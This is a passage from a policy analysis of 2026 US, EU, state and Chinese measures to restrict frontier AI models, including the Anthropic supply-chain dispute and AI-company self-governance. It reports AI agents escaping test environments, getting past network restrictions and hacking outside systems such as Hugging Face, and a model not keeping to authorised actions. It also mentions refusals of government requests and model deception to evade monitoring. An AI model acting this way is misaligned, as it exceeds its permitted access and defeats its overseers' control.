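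The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the Pentagon on more general grounds, arguing that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. A commander would have good reason to worry about software that might refuse an order halfway through an operation. This risk is a reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't by itself justify stopping other companies from dealing with the original one.

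### From ultimatum to designation

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. As Lin later observed, the threat to use the Act implied that the company was essential to national security.

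Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The law firm Willkie (2026) noted that neither post cited any legal authority.

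The formal designation is dated 3 March and reached Anthropic on 4 March, though some accounts date it to 5 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to defence contracts. Anthropic was the first US company to receive the label publicly, according to CGTN (2026).

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum on 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the decision. It described Claude as a "black box" controlled by a hostile company that might disable or alter it during a war. Two days later, Michael told Amodei in an email about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage American forces, although a negotiator might reasonably keep talking while a penalty takes effect.

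Civilian agencies had started to act within hours of Trump's post. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and the Treasury later stopped using its products. Anthropic told the court that if the measures stood, its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers would fall by 50 to 100 percent. It expected to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

### Two statutes and two courts

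Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes at once, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

The California case concerned section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, which lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. He must first consult officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress. Lin provisionally blocked the designation and the two social media orders on 26 March, and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August.

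Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk, and that nothing in section 3252 allowed Hegseth to order a wider boycott. The Pentagon conceded that it had made procedural errors. Lin did not require the government to keep buying Claude, and agencies could still end their contracts lawfully.

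The case in Washington concerned section 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains. Under that section, the risk can come from "any person" and includes the possibility that someone might "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears such cases directly, refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing financial harm "to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

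On 25 September, the same three D.C. Circuit judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but they held that the statute applies to what a supplier does, whatever its reasons.

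The two courts split largely because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 requires an adversary, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions on the statute before her. The courts did disagree about the Constitution, as the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims.

Lin and the D.C. Circuit also drew different conclusions from how Claude works. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. To change it, Anthropic must supply a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply an altered version, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also pointed to occasions when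 Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic had since resolved these refusals.

The majority's reading could apply to many other companies, since developers generally train their models to refuse some requests. A law-firm alert in the National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, suggests that the government could now use the statute against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority's reading, writing in dissent that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk that justifies a blacklist, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

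On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials filed in support, calling the designation process a "sham" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They argued that it would discourage developers from building safeguards. On 18 November, the administration opposed the request, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

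The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, however.

In the meantime the section 4713 designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's injunction still prevents the government from enforcing the general ban on Anthropic's technology, so civilian agencies may use it. The win in California has brought contractors limited relief because, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted, the government needed to win only one case.

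### The two cases compared

| | Export order | Supply-chain risk designation |
|---|---|---|
| Lever | Licence requirement under export law | Exclusion from defence procurement under two statutes |
| Deciding official | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, after an order from Trump |
| Notice | None in the letter, which took effect at once; Michael says officials had first asked for a withdrawal | A three-day ultimatum, then a formal letter with immediate effect |
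| Reasons given | No details in the letter; verbal evidence of a jailbreak | A four-page memorandum, which Anthropic saw only after it had sued |
| Route of appeal | A licence application or a lawsuit; an outside company sued | 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon; lawsuits in two courts |
| Effect on the model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable to everyone for about 18 days | Removal from Pentagon systems and defence work; still on sale elsewhere, with both restrictions in place |

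The export order shows that the US government can take a frontier model out of public use within hours. Commerce did not need a failed test, the agreement of other agencies or a new statute. Its legal argument was doubtful, but this made little difference in June, because a company that defies an export order and then loses in court has broken the law. Anthropic chose to comply with the order before arguing against it.

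Commerce's power depended on Anthropic keeping the models on computers it controlled. A similar order would have done little to restrict an open-weight model after its release. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available.

The Pentagon had less control over Anthropic. It could stop using Claude and require its contractors to do the same on defence work, but this did not make Anthropic change its terms. Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from every military supplier failed in court. Anthropic had many other customers, and its valuation rose while Lin's provisional order was in force. A developer that relied on the Pentagon for most of its income might have given in by the February deadline.

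Different parts of the government also treated Anthropic differently. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use the model, according to news reports that month. The Pentagon objected to limits on what Claude could do, while the Commerce Department acted because Fable's limits might be too easy to get around.

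Both cases involve a company that had quarrelled publicly with the administration, which makes it hard to generalise from them. Lin found that the February measures were retaliation. No court has made such a finding about the export order, which could have been a response to the jailbreak, to the earlier quarrel or to both. Critics say that powers like these invite favouritism. Testing that claim would require knowing how Commerce treats a company on good terms with the White House when its model has a similar flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a poor comparison, because officials asked for limits before its release and had no public model to recall.

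Other companies may have received orders that the public doesn't know about, because is-informed letters are confidential. Anthropic could not have hidden the loss of a service used by hundreds of millions of people, and it published a statement the same day. But a developer that received a letter before launch could postpone the release and give some other reason.

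## What the laws already in force require

Congress did not have AI models in mind when it passed the export and procurement laws that officials used against Anthropic. The European Union, California, New York and China have made rules aimed at such models. Most of these rules require a developer to study and report on the dangers of its model, but let the developer decide whether to release it. China's rules are the main exception.

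### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It sets basic duties for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently, and stricter duties for the most capable of them. The basic duties, in *Article 53* of the European Commission's consolidated text, require a developer to keep technical documentation ready for regulators, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

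The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that a very capable model will do large-scale harm to health, security or rights in the EU. The law firm Steptoe explains that the Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt its developer from these duties, whereas the White House framework does not cover open models.

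*Article 52*, also in the European Commission's text, gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes the threshold or after it learns that the model will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for reconsideration after six months if it has new reasons. A developer has no such procedure if the NSA labels its model as covered, and it cannot see the NSA's threshold.

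*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out four further duties. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; keep the model and its hardware secure; and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office.

The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how many days count as undue delay. Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice in 2025 to fill in such details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety and security chapter went "far beyond current industry practices". According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch group that analysed the Code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The chapter (Samwald,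 Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) also allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

The Code also requires a Model Report before release. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report includes the risks the developer found, the safeguards it applied and any outside evaluations. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to approve it before the model is released. A developer acting in good faith can release the model with an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later.

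OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, but Meta and the major Chinese developers had not by January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A developer that refuses to sign still has the legal duties and must show the Commission in some other adequate way that it complies, which may be more work.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require changes. Its strongest power, under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, is to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

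Under *Article 101* of the same European Commission text, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above 500 million euros. The Commission cannot switch a model off itself, so a rich developer could in theory risk the fine and keep selling, but it would be openly breaking the law in a market it presumably wants to stay in.

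The conditions for a recall are looser than those for safeguards. Article 93 lets the Commission ask for safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A request for a withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate" under the Act, though a court might well demand more evidence.

Developers have more protection against fines. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no comparable hearing before the US Commerce Department's export order took effect in June.

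In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical talks with developers "a first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where talks are not enough.

### The first requests, and a dispute about tests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who represents developers that have dealt with the office, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data. The other covered safety and security, outside evaluations, and how developers monitor models after release.

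In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, disclosed that the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, connects the requests to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Virkkunen also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. This was her opinion, and the Commission had not asked either company to withdraw anything.

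In early December, unnamed people told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The answers had arrived on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* on KultureGeek, a small French technology site.

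Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A Commission official said the Act does not apply during testing, but does apply if a model gets out of the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

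The text of the Act gives little support to the official's answer. It defines placing a model on the market as first making it available there, and a developer whose model escapes has not done that in any ordinary sense. The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. Article 52 also requires notice once a developer knows that its model will pass the threshold, which can be long before release. If the whole Act applied only after launch, parts of both articles would have little purpose. The research exclusion would also not protect a developer whose model was already on sale when the test went wrong.

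### Military and intelligence uses in Europe

*Article 2* of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies and intelligence services. The Act also does not affect the member states' powers over national security.

Because of the word "exclusively", a product sold to the public remains under the Act even if the developer also sells the model to a defence ministry. A version built only for an intelligence agency would probably fall outside the Act, although the clause refers to AI systems, not the models inside them. The AI Office would then have little authority over a model's most secret uses. The Act also gives intelligence agencies no role in supervising civilian models, so Europe has no counterpart to the NSA's position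 under the American order.

### California and New York

California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

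A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessment of catastrophic risks and the role of outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic under the law if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The law excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, so a developer does not have to assess the risks of the Pentagon's lawful use of its model.

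The law also covers models that nobody outside the company has seen. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

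New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, having already agreed changes with the legislature, she complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, dropped the original bill's ban on deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have given the state its clearest legal ground for stopping a release.

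The two states now require the same safety frameworks and transparency reports and use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York sets a shorter deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, 72 hours. It also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services, where large developers must file a statement about themselves and their ownership. The office can write further rules, so New York's requirements may grow without a new statute. The final act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Before the amendments, Mondaq reported that the governor wanted to reduce the caps to these amounts from $10 million and $30 million.

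Both laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. As far as is publicly known, the hacks of summer 2026 hurt nobody. If both laws had applied, the developers could probably have argued that they had nothing to report.

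### Consumer-protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry, including AI. A developer that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers. The FTC could also argue that releasing a model with poor security is unfair to people who suffer harm they could not reasonably have avoided.

On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. In such an investigation the FTC can compel a company to hand over documents, but to restrict a model it would need a settlement, an order at the end of its own proceedings, or a court injunction.

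Such orders can be far-reaching. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models it had developed from users' pictures. But Everalbum was a small company that settled, and the FTC has since become more reluctant to impose such orders. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write product reviews, and cited Trump's AI policy as a reason.

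### Registration in China

China requires official clearance before a company opens a generative AI service to the public. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. This is formally a filing, but in practice the company waits for the authorities to accept it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the process with its provincial offices. They had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

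The assessments mostly cover the content a service produces. The first detailed technical standard for them, published in 2024, lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Testers ask the service a sample of questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. A model could do well on such a test and still be very good at finding software flaws.

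The police have a formal role. The Ministry of Public Security was one of seven bodies that issued the 2023 measures, and under older rules on internet services, companies submit their security assessments to both the police and the internet regulator. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, was not among the seven, though that doesn't rule out informal influence.

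The measures do not cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, such as one that only uses the model internally. They probably also do not cover publishing a model's weights for foreign developers, although other Chinese laws may apply.

### One developer's obligations

Suppose a developer in San Francisco has annual revenue of $2 billion and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds both the European and American thresholds. The developer has signed the Code of Practice and plans to launch the model in Europe and the United States in March 2027.

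| When | What it must provide | To whom | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations | Notification with supporting information | European Commission | EU AI Act |
| Before it operates in New York as a large developer | Statement about itself and its ownership | Office in the Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act |
| Normally every three months | Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Emergency Services in California; the new office in New York | SB 53; RAISE Act |
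| By launch | Model Report | AI Office | Code of Practice |
| By launch | Summary of training content | The public | EU AI Act |
| By launch | Safety framework and transparency report | The public | SB 53; RAISE Act |

The first deadline will usually fall long before launch, because companies plan the computation for a large training run in advance. The Commission may therefore know about the model months before its release.

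Suppose that in April the model escapes the developer's control and disables a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. If the hospital is in Europe, the developer would probably have two days to tell the AI Office. New York would allow 72 hours and California 15 days, and if lives were still in danger the developer would have to alert an authority within 24 hours.

None of the bodies in the table has to approve the launch. The Commission could ask the developer to withdraw the model afterwards and could fine it up to about $60 million. If it tried to stop the launch, it would face the same argument about unreleased models that it faces over the summer's hacks. The attorneys general of California and New York could sue over a missing or false report, but neither state's law lets them forbid the release on the grounds that the model is dangerous. A fine of $1 million would be 0.05 percent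 of this developer's yearly revenue. To offer the service to the public in mainland China, the company would first have to complete the assessment and registration.

### Whether officials have used their power to block a model

China has used its power to delay the public release of AI services until it approves them. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, after it had received approval. Other services that launched that day had also been waiting for approval. It is harder to find out how many models the authorities have rejected, because the public lists show only the ones they accepted.

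By early December 2026, the European Commission had not used its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and had not announced a fine under these rules. It had held these powers for only four months. Its dispute with OpenAI and Anthropic may settle whether it can act on a model before release, when a block would be most useful.

The FTC could use American consumer-protection law to seek an order against a frontier model, but it is not publicly known to have done so. Congress has not created a more direct power. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

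## The view that companies should govern themselves

Outside China, no major law in force makes a developer wait for official approval before releasing a frontier model. Several influential people in Washington want to keep it that way. They would let developers decide what is safe to train and release, and leave courts and existing regulators to deal with any harm.

President Trump holds the simplest version of this view. On 29 September 2026 he said of the companies, "They're going to police themselves," according to The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026). He has not applied this view consistently. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports that two weeks earlier he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". By then his officials had already limited releases by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

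David Sacks makes the fullest case for self-governance. He was the White House's AI czar until the spring of 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says worry about AI is "becoming a panic". Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, argues mainly that existing law covers AI's harms.

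### The case for leaving it to developers

In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both said that the industry should "pace the frontier", meaning slow down its most advanced work. Sacks replied on X, "I don't see what you see in the lab," and said that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post.

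Developers know their models best. They chose the training data, watched the model change during training and can test it without its safeguards, whereas the NSA gets a model for 30 days at most. But a company that knows its model is dangerous may still want to sell it, so advocates of self-governance also have to explain why the company would hold back. Sacks says it would do so out of self-interest, because developers face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and because customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably.

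A second argument is that rules written now would soon be wrong. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. The company published its safety framework in 2023, revised it in 2025 and began rewriting it in August 2026, when its models were reaching thresholds it had set years earlier. A statute that copied the 2023 version would soon have been out of date. However, legislators can leave the details to a body that updates them, as New York has done with its new office and the EU with its Code of Practice.

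Sacks also objects that an approval body would cause delay. In August he attacked a proposal that he attributed to Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. The proposal would create a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account, quotes him calling the proposed body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He pointed out that regulators take years to approve drugs and aircraft. "China's gonna win if we do this," he said. He also predicted regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves and smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

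How much ground the United States would lose to China depends on how long a review takes. A review lasting several years would be disastrous for a product that is out of date within months, but a 30-day review is not much longer than the pauses OpenAI has chosen to take. Sacks's advice to Anthropic and OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with his worry about China. He says that the two companies are the frontier, so the country would lose as much of its lead from a slowdown they chose as from one the government imposed. He could answer that a company slows down only for the models it is worried about, while a review queue delays harmless ones too.

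### What the developers want

Most leading developers do not argue for self-governance without binding rules. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. Reuters reported in September that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. Anthropic has said that the government should have a statutory power to block unsafe releases. Meta's view is closer to Sacks's. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has distanced the company from calls for a slowdown.

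Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the usual reason for wanting rules in an interview with NPR. "There's a collective action problem here," he said (KMUW, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*, 2026). Every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows alone loses customers and researchers to the others and leaves the overall danger much the same. Clark said that Anthropic had slowed down several times anyway, but he did not say what it had slowed, when or for how long.

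Sacks thinks the companies are asking for a cartel, yet he also told them that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, so two companies that Sacks says have a duopoly would take a legal risk by following this advice. He may have meant that each should decide separately, but then neither could rely on the other, which is the problem Clark described.

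### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of the documents developers write to govern themselves. It covers three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In each, OpenAI looks for models that could contribute to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This threshold is much higher than the one in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

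Each kind of capability has two thresholds: "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

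OpenAI's staff test a new model against these thresholds and write up the results. If the model reaches High, the company must have adequate safeguards before releasing it, and if it reaches Critical, the company must also have them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model. A committee of the board oversees the process.

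OpenAI applied these rules to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. The model did well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level. Before reaching a final answer, OpenAI isolated the testing environments, restricted the model's network access and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also stopped any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed that the model was OpenAI's first at the Critical level. Two days later, the company began releasing it but limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group.

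OpenAI can still release a model that reaches the highest threshold. It must add safeguards, but it decides when they are good enough. Outsiders can check whether the company followed its procedure more easily than whether its decision was right.

Part of this system is no longer voluntary. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can break the law by ignoring rules it wrote itself. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet Californian and European requirements. The company said its Preparedness Framework also includes internal practices that go beyond the law, though it remains free to drop those practices.

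### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The accord then sets out four layers of control.

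| Layer | What each company promises | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers; keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | How dangerous a model must be before the company stops |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Whether the team can overrule managers who want to release a model |
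| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Who qualifies, and what access they get |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes any problems | Whether the government or the public sees the reports |

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no regulatory requirements. The accord says that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense.

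Under the accord, each company hires its own outside auditor and none inspects a rival, although Elon Musk, one of the signatories, said that the companies would be "grading each other's homework". Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits.

AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies were already taking some of the measures in the accord, or had committed to them before. But the accord commits all six companies to the same list, including an outside assessment and a board committee. By December the Super Intelligence Force had set dates for several of the promises, though it had no way to punish a company that missed one.

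### Whether existing law is enough

Clayton said in a CNBC interview on 30 September, reported by Asianet Newsable, that the country already has consumer-protection and product-liability laws, as well as the Justice Department and other agencies, to deal with harm from AI. In October he said of developers whose models hack other people's websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

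Under product-liability law, the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes. A patient injured because an AI agent disabled a hospital's equipment might have a good claim. Many other victims would struggle, because American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, and claimants usually cannot use product-liability law to recover purely financial losses. A company that had to investigate a break-in and rebuild its systems would probably have to sue for negligence instead and show that the developer had been careless.

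Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. A developer cannot pay out more than it owns, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it little more reason to prevent a $10 trillion disaster than one just large enough to bankrupt it. And the victims have to find out whose model was responsible.

From 9 December 2026, European law will make some claims easier by treating standalone software as a product under strict liability, so claimants will not have to prove carelessness. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, presents this as the choice Sacks recommends. The comparison is limited because the EU has also kept the AI Act, and the new liability rules compensate individuals, not companies. The Trump administration's March proposal to shield developers from some state penalties would also weaken the existing law on which the argument depends.

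Clayton seems to want more than existing law provides. He told CNBC that the government would treat AI as it once treated aviation, by promoting the industry and safety together. But the American government certifies aircraft designs before airlines can carry passengers in them, which is why Sacks uses aviation as a warning. In October Clayton said that his task force was considering requiring developers to report incidents, which would be a new federal duty.

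### Pauses and a shelved model

The best evidence for self-government comes from OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the company's response to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July and to the early test results for Astra. OpenAI had paused for two weeks the reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, of models it was preparing for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That run started again on 28 August.

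A second halt came after a model in training got past network restrictions on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's later account. On 28 September, news broke that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

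No public order required any of this. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said the next day. Early reports described the release as cancelled, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It may therefore still release the model. The document also says that OpenAI now requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

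It is hard to tell how much these decisions cost. Training runs are expensive to interrupt, and a delayed model gives competitors time, but the pauses lasted only days or weeks, and customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra while its successor remained unreleased. As Sacks said, OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful after Hugging Face. The pauses show that a developer will slow down after a public embarrassment, but they are weaker evidence that one would do so after finding a problem nobody else knows about, with a rival about to overtake it.

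### Promises that depend on competitors

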